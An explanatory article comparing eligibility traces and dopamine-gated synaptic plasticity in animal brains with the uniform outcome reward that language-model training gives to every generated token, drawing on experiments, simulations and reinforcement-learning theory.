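# Eligibility traces and dopamine-gated plasticity compared with uniform outcome credit across generated tokens

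## What is the credit assignment problem, in brains and in language models?

Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier events a learner should strengthen or weaken in response to a later reward. Animals face it because food and water often come seconds after the useful action. The problem also arises in training language models, the neural networks that generate text, when only the finished answer is graded. Many connections between nerve cells seem to keep a fading mark of recent activity, called an eligibility trace, which a later burst of the brain chemical dopamine can turn into a lasting change. People who train language models commonly apply the same score to every piece of text in an answer.

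Suppose a thirsty mouse pushes a lever and a drop of water arrives two seconds later. In between, the mouse has sniffed at a wall and turned round. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, explain why it is hard for a nervous system to link the water to the lever push. The reward always lags behind the action, and meanwhile the animal keeps moving and taking in sensations, most of which have nothing to do with the water. Rewards are also sparse in nature, so the animal gets few chances to learn which movement produced them. The task would be trivial if the animal could still see evidence of its choice when the outcome arrived, as *Active maintenance of eligibility trace in rodent prefrontal cortex* notes, but often that evidence is gone.

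Suppose a language model receives a mathematics problem and writes 2,000 tokens in reply. A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The reply may contain a false start, a substitution that solves the problem, and several hundred tokens of filler. A program compares the last line with the known answer, finds a match and returns the number 1. The training procedure receives only this number, which would have been the same if the model had made two mistakes and recovered.

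Minsky (1961) described the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a task that takes a million decisions, such as winning a chess game, and asked whether each decision could receive a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works in special cases, where the connections that receive the credit are independent enough of one another, but that machines with such independent connections are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

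Minsky cited a program by Friedberg as an example of failure. It generated random 64-instruction programs for a simple simulated computer and ran them on small tasks, such as computing the AND of two bits. After a success, it made each instruction in the successful program more likely to reappear in the same position. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. A follow-up paper attributed part of the problem to the search changing one instruction at a time, which was too small a step to make progress. Minsky blamed credit assignment. He argued that instructions produce a success by working in groups, so crediting them individually misplaces the credit.

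### Which moment, and which connection?

The credit assignment problem has a temporal part and a structural part. The temporal part is to determine which moment earned the reward, for example the push on a lever or the turn of the head a second later. The structural part is to determine which part of the learner was responsible for what happened at that moment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction, with temporal credit going to decisions and structural credit to the individual parameters of a network.

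Even if the mouse's brain knew that the push was what counted, it would still have to work out which connections to credit. A vast number would have been active during the push, and most would have had little to do with it. *Spatio-Temporal Credit Assignment in Neuronal Population Learning* explains that any single connection receives only a little information about the task, its signal lasts milliseconds, and the animal's decision emerges from a non-linear combination of a great many such signals. The brain could credit all connections alike, but *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* calls this highly inefficient, because different cues, contexts and actions contribute differently to an unexpected reward.

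Some kinds of learning avoid both questions. *Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Wisconsin web page, draws this contrast with supervised learning, in which the learner compares each output with a correct answer and the comparison also yields an error for each internal unit. The first and longest stage of a language model's training is supervised in this way, because the model predicts the next token of existing text and the text supplies the correct token at every position. The credit problem returns when trainers let the model write its own answer and grade it only at the end.

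### Neurons, synapses and dopamine

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes. A spike travels down the cell's output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The sending cell is called presynaptic and the receiving cell postsynaptic. The strength of this influence is the synaptic weight. Experimenters can measure it by the size of the voltage change that one incoming spike produces, or by the volume of the spine, a tiny bump on the receiving cell where the synapse sits. Brains are usually thought to learn through long-lasting changes in these weights.

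The classic proposal for what changes a synapse's weight comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb and is summarized as "fire together, wire together". Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, state the condition more exactly. Hebbian learning needs two factors, a spike arriving at the synapse and activity in the receiving cell, and neither changes the weight alone. The slogan is a little too narrow, because the receiving cell need not fire; a sufficient change in its voltage can be enough.

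Hebbian learning is attractively simple because it uses only information available at the synapse, but it doesn't take reward into account. The cells that moved the mouse's paw fired together, and so did the cells that turned its head, so a purely Hebbian rule would strengthen the connections within both sets whether or not water followed. The timescales also differ, a problem Gerstner and colleagues put at the centre of their review. Spikes take milliseconds, whereas reaching for an object or walking into the next room takes seconds.

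Neuromodulators can supply the missing information. These chemicals alter how neurons respond or how synapses change, whether or not they also pass a quick signal from one cell to the next. Dopamine matters most here. The cells that release it are in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain and send their fibres mainly to the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions. Because these fibres branch so widely, one burst of dopamine reaches a great many synapses at nearly the same time. This makes it well suited to signalling how good an outcome was, but not which synapse deserves the credit.

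### Policies, trajectories and gradients

The terms used for language models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. To produce an answer, the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A trajectory is one complete run of this process, here one complete answer.

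An outcome reward is a single score for a finished trajectory. In the mathematics example, it is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and no reward arrives during the first 1,999 tokens. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward over many answers.

Changing the policy means changing the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. They are the counterpart of synaptic weights, and large models have billions of them. The gradient of a quantity lists, for each weight, how fast the quantity would rise as that weight increases. Moving all the weights a small step along the gradient therefore raises the quantity.

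The trainers cannot take the gradient of the correctness check directly, because the check is a separate program that returns 0 or 1 for a finished piece of text. But they can compute the gradient of the log-probability that the network gave to a token it chose. This gradient, called the score, gives the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. It largely answers the structural question for any one token, because it shows how a small change in each weight would affect that token's probability. It doesn't help answer the temporal question, because each of the 2,000 tokens has a gradient, including the useless ones.

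### Better or worse than expected

A raw reward is a poor teaching signal, because a learner that always receives 1 learns nothing from another 1. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is the reward the learner expected. This expectation can be a running average that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward, a method Bech and colleagues trace to early models of learning by Bush and Mosteller. Suppose the mouse expects 0.5 and the fraction is 0.2. If it receives water worth 1, the difference is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the expectation rises to 0.6. If no water comes on the next trial, the difference is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and the expectation falls to 0.48. The positive difference is a reason to strengthen what the mouse did, and the negative one is a reason to weaken it, even though the raw reward on the second trial was zero rather than negative. The same subtraction works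 for a language model. If the model solves a problem one time in four, a correct answer counts for +0.75 and a wrong one for −0.25.

This difference comes once per trial, when the outcome is known. Bech and colleagues explain that a running average of this kind also fails to learn chains of cues. If a tone predicts water and a light then comes to predict the tone, animals learn that the light matters too, but the average does not capture this. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) presented temporal-difference learning as a general class of methods. These methods divide the trial into steps and predict future reward at each one.

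The temporal-difference error is the reward received at a step plus the change in predicted future reward across that step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $V_t$ is the prediction before the step, and $V_{t+1}$ is the prediction after it. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and is set to 1 in this example. Suppose a tone comes without warning and is followed by water, a reward of 1, four times out of five. When the tone sounds, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.8 but no water has come yet, so the error is 0 + 0.8 − 0 = +0.8. When the water arrives, no further reward is expected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.8 = +0.2. On the one trial in five without water, this second error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. If the prediction of 0.8 is right, the second errors average to zero over many trials.

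The learner builds its predictions from these errors, moving $V_t$ a small way in the direction of $\delta_t$ after each step. At first only the water produces an error, which raises the prediction for the moment just before it. On later trials, reaching that moment raises the predicted reward, so it produces an error that raises the prediction for the moment before, and so on back to the tone. In a language model the steps would be tokens. If a predictor put the chance of a correct answer at 0.3 before a substitution and at 0.7 after it, the error at that point would be +0.4, long before anyone checked the answer.

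Brief (phasic) rises and dips in the firing of dopamine neurons resemble such an error. Researchers still debate this interpretation, though, because the same neurons also change their firing around the start of movements that involve no reward or cue (Long and Masmanidis, 2025, *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*).

### The general form

In 1992 a computer scientist wrote down a family of learning rules for networks whose units fire at random with adjustable probabilities. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, called them REINFORCE, and each of them changes a weight $w$ by

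$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step, $r$ is the reward and $b$ the baseline. The last factor, $e$, he called the characteristic eligibility of the weight. It is the score from above, taken for a single weight: how fast the log-probability of what the unit just did would rise with that weight.

For a simple unit that either fires or stays silent, the eligibility of a connection is $(y - p)\,x$, where $x$ is the input on the connection, $p$ is the probability that the unit would fire, and $y$ is 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not. With an input of 1 and a firing probability of 0.3, the eligibility is +0.7 if the unit fires and −0.3 if it stays silent. A good outcome therefore makes the unit more likely to repeat what it did. With no input, the eligibility is zero because the connection did not affect whether the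 unit fired.

Williams proved that, with one learning rate for all weights, the average change under such a rule is exactly the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward, though a single trial can push a weight the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change this result, as long as the baseline does not depend on what the unit has just done. In the example, the unit fires 30 per cent of the time, and 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, so the effect of subtracting a fixed amount from every reward cancels over many trials. His analysis gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another, though he reported a general belief that comparing reward with expectation improves learning. He also gave a version for episodes with a single reward at the end, in which each weight's record is the sum of its eligibilities over all the steps.

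Dopamine-gated plasticity and outcome-based training of language models both fit a looser statement of the same form:

$$\text{weight change} = \text{learning rate} \times \text{reward signal} \times \text{record of past activity}$$

The reward signal is usually the difference between the actual and expected reward, so it can be negative. Each weight has its own record, which holds some information about its activity before the reward came. If the learning rate is 0.1, the reward signal is +0.5 and the record is 0.8, the weight rises by their product, 0.04; if the reward signal is −0.5, the weight falls by 0.04. A weight whose record is zero doesn't change, however large the reward.

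## How does a three-factor rule link a late reward to an earlier event?

A three-factor rule splits learning at a synapse into two steps. When the presynaptic and postsynaptic cells are active together, they leave an eligibility trace at the synapse, which doesn't change its strength. Later a third factor, such as a burst of dopamine, converts whatever is left of the trace into a weight change, so the cells don't have to be firing when the reward comes. The dopamine can reach every synapse equally because the trace marks the ones to change.

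The review *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* illustrates this with an animal that turns left at the junction of a T-shaped maze and then finds food. Cells in the hippocampus that represent the junction fire together with cells in the striatum that represent turning left, so the synapses between them acquire a trace. The cells for turning right stay silent, so the synapses onto them acquire no trace. The food then triggers a success signal that reaches both sets of synapses but strengthens only those with a trace.

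Gerstner and colleagues trace three-factor rules back to Crow in the 1960s, if not earlier. The term "eligibility" appears in work by Klopf, by Sutton and Barto, and by Barto, Sutton and Anderson. Some of the early work left it unclear whether an incoming spike was enough to make a synapse eligible, but Barto, Sutton and Anderson also required activity in the receiving cell. Without that requirement, the junction cells' synapses onto the cells for turning right in the maze would also become eligible, and the food would strengthen the wrong turn along with the correct one.

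### The two equations

Gerstner and colleagues describe a synapse with two quantities, its weight $w$ and its trace $e$. The trace follows

$$\frac{de}{dt} = \eta\, f(\text{pre})\, g(\text{post}) - \frac{e}{\tau}$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ turn the activity of the presynaptic and postsynaptic cells into numbers, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because the rule multiplies $f$ by $g$, the trace grows only when both are non-zero. The last term makes the trace fade at a rate proportional to its size, and a larger time constant $\tau$, measured in seconds, makes it fade more slowly.

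The weight follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = e \times M(t)$$

where $M$ is the third factor, usually the amount by which a neuromodulator departs from its normal level. In the simplest version, $M$ is the same at every synapse. If $M$ is zero, the weight stays where it is, however large the trace. Gerstner and colleagues call a change in the trace a candidate weight change. They think of the trace as a temporary state of the molecules in the spine, which standard electrical recordings do not reveal directly.

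Once the joint activity stops, only the fading term is left, so a trace that started at $e_0$ shrinks to $e_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$ after $t$ seconds (the unsubscripted $e$ is the constant 2.718). If the dopamine burst is short compared with $\tau$, the weight changes by roughly the remaining trace times the total size of the burst.

In the thirsty mouse example, one synapse connects a cell that responds to the sight of the lever with a cell that helps drive the push. When both fire, the synapse's trace jumps to 1. The trace then decays with $\tau$ = 1 s while the mouse sniffs at the wall, falling to 0.37 after one second and 0.14 after two. Water then arrives unexpectedly, and a dopamine burst of total size 0.5 follows, so the weight rises by about 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07. A neighbouring synapse that received input while its target cell was silent has no trace, so its weight does not change.

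However, a synapse that helped turn the head one second before the water still has a trace of 0.37, so it gains about 0.18. That is more than twice what the lever synapse gains, although the head turn did not produce the water. On a single trial, a fading trace gives the most credit to whatever happened last. The rule can separate the push from the head turn only over many trials, because the push comes before the water every time and the head turn does not.

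A negative $M$ reverses the direction of the change. If the mouse expects water and none arrives, dopamine dips below its normal level. A dip totaling −0.5 weakens the lever synapse by 0.07, which makes the push a little less likely. Gerstner and colleagues point out that a brain could do the same with two neuromodulators, one for positive values of $M$ and one for negative. In some models the trace can also be negative, usually because the cells fired in the wrong order. A dopamine burst then weakens the synapse, and a dip strengthens it.

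### How long should a trace last?

The time constant determines which events a reward can still reach. With $\tau$ = 1 s, 37 per cent of the trace remains after one second but only 0.7 per cent after five, so a reward five seconds late has almost nothing to act on. Other time constants give very different results:

| Time constant τ | Left after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 5 s | After 10 s |
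|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.7% | 0.005% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 s | 37% | 14% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 2 s | 61% | 37% | 22% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10 s | 90% | 82% | 74% | 61% | 37% |

A longer trace can span a longer delay, but it also lets the reward strengthen earlier actions that did not produce it. Suppose an infant reaches for a bottle five, three and one seconds before milk arrives, and gets hold of it only on the last attempt. With a time constant of 0.2 s, less than one per cent of the trace from the start of the successful reach remains when the milk arrives, and the infant learns almost nothing from it. With a time constant of 10 s, 90 per cent of that trace remains, but so do 74 and 61 per cent of the traces from the second and first misses. The milk would then strengthen the failed movements nearly as much as the successful one. A time constant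 of 1 s leaves 37 per cent for the success, and 5 and 0.7 per cent for the second and first misses.

Theorists used this kind of reasoning to predict that the trace for elementary actions such as grasping would last roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds, well before experimenters could measure one. The lower end suits quick movements with an immediate result. The prediction depends on how quickly one attempt follows another, so it does not apply to learning in which the relevant event happened minutes or hours earlier.

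### Why doesn't other activity drown out the trace?

While the mouse waits for the water, other cells keep firing, and their synapses acquire fresher traces than the one at the lever synapse. Earlier models avoided this difficulty by assuming that the network stayed quiet until the reward, or that the cells responsible kept firing until it came. Izhikevich (2007), in *Solving the Distal Reward Problem through Linkage of STDP and Dopamine Signaling*, simulated a network without either assumption. The "distal reward problem" in the title is what behavioural researchers call temporal credit assignment.

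The model, as described in Izhikevich (2012), a patent application of the same title, has 1,000 simulated neurons and 100,000 synapses, of which about 80,000 are excitatory and can change. Each neuron fires about once a second. The trace follows spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a form of Hebbian learning. It rises if the presynaptic cell fires just before the postsynaptic cell and falls if the order is reversed. The effect is large only when the spikes are tens of milliseconds apart or less. The trace decays with a time constant of 1 s, and dopamine decays with a time constant of 0.2 s. A reward raises dopamine by about 250 times its resting concentration, so the weights hardly change between rewards.

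In a simulated network, Izhikevich picked one excitatory synapse at random and set its strength to zero. Whenever its postsynaptic cell fired within 10 milliseconds after its presynaptic cell, the whole network received a pulse of dopamine between one and three seconds later. At first the two cells fired in this way only by chance, every few minutes. He ran the simulation 50 times, with a different synapse and different delays each time. In 42 runs the chosen synapse reached the maximum strength within an hour of simulated time, after about 40 rewards. Other synapses changed too, but none reached the maximum.

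The explanation has two parts. The first is that new coincidences rarely disturb the trace at the chosen synapse. Its two cells keep firing during the delay, but at one spike a second each, they fire within 50 milliseconds of each other only about once every 20 seconds. The chance of a new coincidence disturbing the trace during a delay of one to three seconds is therefore roughly 5 to 15 per cent. On most trials the trace only fades, and some of it is left when the dopamine arrives.

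At the same rate of coincidence, about 4,000 of the remaining 80,000 synapses have a chance pairing in the last second before any given reward, and the dopamine changes all of them. Because the order of their spikes is random, a synapse that one reward strengthens is about as likely to be weakened by another, and over many rewards the changes mostly cancel. These synapses weaken slightly on average because Izhikevich made the weakening side of the STDP rule larger than the strengthening side. The chosen synapse is the only one whose spikes come in the strengthening order before every reward. The trace therefore can't identify the cause from a single reward, and the rule relies largely on repetition to single out that synapse.

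A larger version of the task resembled animal training. Izhikevich stimulated a group of 50 neurons and counted the spikes that followed in two other groups, A and B. If A fired more than B, the network received dopamine up to a second later. The network gave response A in about half of trials at first, and in nearly 80 per cent after fewer than 100 trials. When he began to reward B instead, the network switched in fewer than 50 trials. It learned the correct response in all 20 repetitions. Rewarding A also gave some credit to the connections to B and to the rest of the network, strengthening them to a lesser degree, because some of those neurons had fired in response to the same stimulus.

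The simulation also reproduced part of temporal-difference learning, which the maze review presents as the other main solution to delayed reward. Izhikevich let one group of neurons control the release of dopamine and applied the same plasticity rule to that group's inputs. He then stimulated a cue group about one second before a group that already triggered dopamine. After a few trials, the cue began to trigger dopamine, and the response to the later stimulus slowly shrank. He did not claim to reproduce the full temporal-difference error, which would have required modeling the circuits through the striatum.

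### Where the cancellation could fail

Low firing rates are important to this account. At ten spikes a second instead of one, two unrelated cells would fire within 50 milliseconds of each other about five times a second, and the original trace would soon be lost among the new ones. Izhikevich accepted this, and argues in the patent as granted that the mechanism works only for precisely timed firing patterns. If a cue merely raised the average firing rate of some cells, they would produce many coincidences in random order, and the synapses would weaken. Soltoggio and Steil (2013), in *Solving the distal reward problem with rare correlations*, dispute the claim that a solution needs millisecond precision. Izhikevich's own explanation partly supports them, since the rarity of chance coincidences is what protects the trace during the delay.

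The cancellation also requires that dopamine not change the shape of the STDP rule. If dopamine made both orders of firing strengthen a synapse, random pairings would no longer cancel. Kotajima, Furuichi and Kohno (2026), in *Dopamine modulation of spike-timing-dependent plasticity for spatio-temporal spike pattern detection*, simulated such a rule in a single neuron that had to recognize a 50-millisecond pattern among 2,000 inputs. When they applied the altered rule throughout the pattern, the neuron also fired at other times in every run. In another version, a small dose of dopamine 10 milliseconds after the pattern raised the success rate from 18 per cent without dopamine to 44 per cent, with no false detections. Larger doses, or dopamine without a delay, strengthened irrelevant inputs. Their delays were at most 30 milliseconds, so the result is relevant to the cancellation but not to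 how a synapse bridges several seconds.

### Choosing an action and predicting its value

Izhikevich's network learned which response to make. Dopamine may also teach the striatum how much reward to expect, and a delay has different effects on this kind of learning. Sosis and Rubin (2025), in *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*, compared three dopamine-dependent rules on both tasks. In all of them, the trace and the dopamine fade with time constants of about 1 s. The rules differ in how the size of a change depends on the current weight, which can range from 0 to 1:

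- The additive rule ignores the current weight and simply stops at the limits.
- The symmetric rule multiplies every change by $w(1-w)$, so a weight close to either limit hardly moves.
- The corticostriatal rule, which Sosis and Rubin adapted from models of the synapses between cortex and striatum, multiplies increases by $1-w$ and decreases by $w$ (in its default setting).

In the action task, two simulated striatal neurons compete, and the one that fires more determines the choice. Sosis and Rubin first silenced the inputs after each choice, much as a rat stops seeing a junction once it has gone down one of the branches. All three rules then learned only when dopamine arrived while some of the trace remained. In another version, the inputs to the chosen neuron kept firing at 70 per cent of their earlier rate. This renewed the trace, and all three rules learned even at long delays. The corticostriatal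 rule did somewhat better with a long delay than with a short one. But sustained firing leaves part of the credit problem to some other mechanism, which has to keep the inputs to the right neuron active.

In the value task, one neuron's firing rate represents the predicted reward, and the dopamine signal is the actual reward minus this prediction. The inputs fire all the time, so there is always a fresh trace and a long delay does not prevent learning. Without a delay, chance variation in the neuron's firing can pull the learned value below the correct one. A few extra spikes raise the prediction, which lowers the dopamine signal, and they usually raise the trace too, so large traces tend to coincide with low dopamine. A three-second delay removed this correlation. With realistic settings, the distortion was small even without a delay.

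The choice of rule mattered more for predicting value. The additive and symmetric rules learned accurate predictions, but the corticostriatal rule did not, because its weight can drift downwards even when the average error is zero. For example, suppose the weight is 0.7, the trace is 1, and errors of +0.1 and −0.1 occur equally often. The positive error raises the weight in proportion to 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03, while the negative error lowers it in proportion to 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

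The same rule did best at choosing actions when Sosis and Rubin swapped the better and worse action every 1,000 steps. It adjusted quickly, while the additive rule was slower and less consistent, and the symmetric rule got stuck near the limits it had reached before the swap. Sosis and Rubin therefore predict that regions of the striatum with different functions use different forms of dopamine-dependent plasticity. They simulated only synapses onto cells with D1 dopamine receptors. In cells with D2 receptors, dopamine changes synaptic strength in the opposite direction.

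## How long does a synapse stay marked?

For decades the eligibility trace was mainly theoretical. Gerstner and colleagues found hardly any data from before 2015 on how long it lasts, apart from a study of locusts. Experiments on rodents now suggest that it lasts about one to several seconds in the striatum and the cortex. In the hippocampus, a similar mark may last for minutes. Synapses can also carry a synaptic tag, which lasts an hour or more and affects how long a change persists.

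Ordinary recordings don't show an eligibility trace, so experimenters infer it. They make two connected cells fire together, wait, and then supply a neuromodulator. If the synapse changes, and neither the firing nor the neuromodulator changes it alone, the firing must have left a trace at the synapse that lasted until the neuromodulator arrived. Experimenters then repeat this with longer waits to find out how long the trace lasts.

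### Single spines in the striatum

Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, looked for a trace in slices of the mouse nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. In a slice, the fibres that release dopamine run among those that release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, so an electrode excites both at once. The experimenters used light to control the two signals separately. To imitate an incoming spike, they used a laser to release glutamate from an inert compound next to a single spine. The dopamine fibres carried a light-sensitive channel, so blue light made them release dopamine throughout the slice.

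A doctoral thesis of the same title by 栁下 (Yagishita) describes the protocol. The laser stimulated a spine, and 10 milliseconds later an electrode made the cell fire three spikes. Ten such pairings took one second. Ten flashes of blue light, lasting 0.3 seconds in all, released a burst of dopamine at a chosen moment before, during or after the pairings. The whole sequence ran 15 times, once every ten seconds. The spine's size 40 and 50 minutes later showed whether the synapse had changed.

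Pairing without dopamine produced no lasting change. The spine grew only if a dopamine burst began between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the pairings began, and it grew most at 0.6 seconds. Dopamine had no effect one second before the pairings began or five seconds after. Gerstner and colleagues add that larger spines went with larger synaptic currents, so the growth reflected a stronger synapse.

They count the delay from the end of the pairings, which makes every figure one second smaller. The best delay becomes −0.4 seconds, in the middle of the pairings, and the longest effective delay becomes 1 second. Counting from the end is a better measure of how long the trace lasts, because each new pairing renews the trace. The trace therefore lasted about a second after the last pairing and had disappeared by four seconds after it.

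### How could a spine detect a delay of one second?

Such a narrow window is surprising because the chemistry that dopamine sets off is slow. The thesis cites an experiment in which 0.3 seconds of dopamine kept protein kinase A (PKA) active for more than a minute in striatal cells. PKA is an enzyme that alters other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. A reaction that lasts that long seems poorly suited to distinguishing a one-second delay from a five-second one.

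Yagishita and colleagues traced the timing to a step before PKA. The proposed chain runs as follows:

1. Pairing lets calcium into the spine. The calcium, carried by a protein called calmodulin, primes the enzyme adenylyl cyclase 1 (AC1).
2. Dopamine acts on D1 receptors, which switch on the primed AC1. AC1 then makes the messenger molecule cyclic AMP (cAMP).
3. The cAMP activates PKA.
4. PKA acts through a protein called DARPP-32 to disable an enzyme that holds CaMKII in check. CaMKII, another enzyme that attaches phosphate to proteins, becomes active, and the spine grows.

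Enzymes called phosphodiesterases break down cAMP, and they work especially fast in the thin outer branches of the cell. Dopamine can therefore build up enough cAMP there to activate PKA only if AC1 is already primed.

*Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the evidence for this chain. The correlation between PKA activity in the spines and spine growth was 0.94. A PKA blocker prevented the growth, and an AC1 blocker prevented the rise in PKA activity.

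CaMKII activity and the primed state of AC1 are both candidates for the trace itself. Gerstner and colleagues consider CaMKII because its activity stays within the stimulated spine and lasts about as long as the window for dopamine. PKA activity spreads through the cell, which fits a dopamine signal better than a mark on one synapse. In Urakubo and colleagues' account, the primed state of AC1 bridges the delay, and CaMKII later helps turn the brief signal into lasting growth.

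Urakubo and colleagues simulated the chain with 15 kinds of molecule and 58 rate constants, and then reduced it to a much simpler model. In the simple version, calcium enters the spine for one second. AC1 does not respond for the first 0.3 seconds, a lag they call the dead time. Its priming $P$ then climbs towards 1 with a time constant of 2 seconds for as long as the delayed calcium signal lasts, and afterwards fades with the same time constant. The change in the synapse is

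$$\Delta w \propto \int P(t)\,D(t)\,dt$$

where $D$ is 1 during the dopamine burst and 0 otherwise. Apart from the dead time, this is the three-factor rule with a trace that has a time constant of 2 seconds. A 0.3-second burst at the very start of the pairing finds no priming. A burst that starts one second later finds an average priming of 0.35. The figure falls to 0.26 for a burst at two seconds and 0.06 for one at five.

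In the model, dopamine has to come second because AC1 responds slowly to calcium but quickly to dopamine, so the calcium signal has to begin first. If AC1 responded slowly to dopamine instead, the window would shift towards dopamine that arrives before the pairing. The spine's small size also matters, because enzymes in the membrane remove cAMP and smaller compartments have more membrane per unit of volume. A sphere with a radius of 0.1 micrometres, about right for a spine, has 100 times as much as a cell body with a radius of 10 micrometres, so the enzymes can remove cAMP much faster in the spine. In the simulation, the window was about one second wide when the radius was below one micrometre, and more than two seconds wide in larger compartments.

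However, the model isn't independent evidence for the length of the window. Earlier measurements of AC1 in isolated insect cell membranes gave a time constant of 13 seconds and a dead time of about 2.5 seconds. Urakubo and colleagues judged conditions in the striatum too different for these values to apply, and chose shorter ones that reproduced the window. Nobody had measured either value in striatal cells. The simulated window also grew longer when the pairing lasted longer, so even in one type of synapse, a single duration for the trace may not apply to every kind of activity.

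Urakubo and colleagues also modeled cells with D2 receptors, in which dopamine inhibits AC1. A dip in dopamine lifts this inhibition, and in the simulation PKA became active if the dip came shortly after pairing. A disappointing outcome could therefore strengthen synapses on D2 cells through nearly the same chemistry. They cite Shindou and colleagues (2019), who found similar plasticity with a 2-second window in cells of the dorsomedial striatum, another part of the striatum.

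### Separate traces for strengthening and weakening in the cortex

The simplest three-factor rule has one trace, and the sign of the third factor determines whether the weight rises or falls. In *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, He, Huertas and colleagues (2015) instead found separate traces for strengthening and weakening in slices of visual and prefrontal cortex. They stimulated two sets of inputs to the same cell. One set fired 10 milliseconds before the cell's burst of spikes, which usually strengthens a synapse, and the other fired 10 milliseconds after the burst, which usually weakens it.

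After 200 pairings, neither set of inputs had changed. Then He and colleagues puffed a neuromodulator onto the cell for ten seconds. Noradrenaline, which the brain releases in states of arousal, strengthened only the inputs that had fired before the cell. Serotonin weakened only the inputs that had fired after the cell. Without pairing, neither chemical had a lasting effect. The two kinds of pairing must therefore have left different traces, each responding to a different chemical.

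Dopamine had no effect in the visual cortex, which receives very little of it. In the prefrontal cortex, both dopamine and noradrenaline strengthened the inputs that had fired before the cell. The third factor therefore differs between regions, and dopamine is only one candidate.

To measure how long the traces last, He and colleagues delayed the puff. The strengthening was about half as large with a 5-second delay and absent with a 10-second delay. The weakening was absent at 5 seconds, though Gerstner and colleagues report that it still occurred at 2.5. These results fit a simple exponential trace only loosely, because a trace that falls by half in 5 seconds should still have a quarter of its original size at 10. Perhaps a quarter was too little to produce a measurable change, or the trace doesn't fade exponentially.

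A ten-second puff after 200 pairings is far from normal experience, so He and colleagues also tried a gentler version. In mice whose own neuromodulator fibres responded to light, they gave one second of flashes after each of 40 single pairings, spaced 20 seconds apart. The synapses strengthened or weakened as before. Inputs that received the same pairings 10 seconds out of step with the flashes did not change. Releasing neuromodulators just before the pairings also had no effect, so the order mattered as well as the interval.

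Noradrenaline acted through β2-adrenergic receptors and serotonin through 5-HT2C receptors. Both receptors can attach to proteins at the synapse, and when He and colleagues loosened this attachment with small peptides, the neuromodulators no longer converted the traces. The synapses could still change under another protocol that needed no added neuromodulator, so the peptides had not disabled plasticity altogether.

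Having two traces could also keep connections from strengthening without limit. He and colleagues simulated a network that had to stay active from a cue until the expected time of a reward. In their rule, the strengthening trace lasts longer, but the weakening trace reaches a higher maximum, and the change in a connection depends on the difference between them when the reward comes. If the activity stops well before the reward, the weakening trace has mostly gone and the connections grow stronger, which prolongs the activity on later trials. Once the activity lasts nearly until the reward, the weakening trace is still large enough to balance the strengthening trace, and the connections stabilize. A rule with only a strengthening trace would keep strengthening the connections at every reward unless the reward signal shrank.

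### A reversal that lasts for minutes in the hippocampus

Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, studied hippocampal slices from young mice. They made each cell fire 20 milliseconds before its input arrived, and repeated this 100 times at five-second intervals. This normally weakened the synapse, to 61 per cent of its original strength in one set of cells and 74 per cent in another.

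They then added dopamine to the bath for 10 to 12 minutes. The result depended on when the dopamine started:

- When it started within a minute of the last pairing, the synapse ended up at 169 per cent of its original strength.
- When it started after 10 minutes, the synapse returned to about its original strength (94 per cent).
- When it started after 30 minutes, the synapse remained weak, at 59 per cent.

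Dopamine without pairing had no significant effect. The synapses also had to keep receiving input while the dopamine was present. When Brzosko and colleagues stopped the input until they had washed the dopamine out, the synapses stayed weak. The mark from the earlier pairing was therefore necessary, but the mark and dopamine together were not enough, although the simplest three-factor rule requires only a trace and a third factor.

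The reversal seems to involve two processes. When Brzosko and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors, which are glutamate receptors that let calcium into the cell, dopamine still removed the weakening but didn't strengthen the synapse beyond its original level. A drug that activates adenylyl cyclase had much the same effect as dopamine, and a PKA blocker prevented the reversal. So the cAMP pathway is involved in both the striatum and the hippocampus, even though their time windows are very different.

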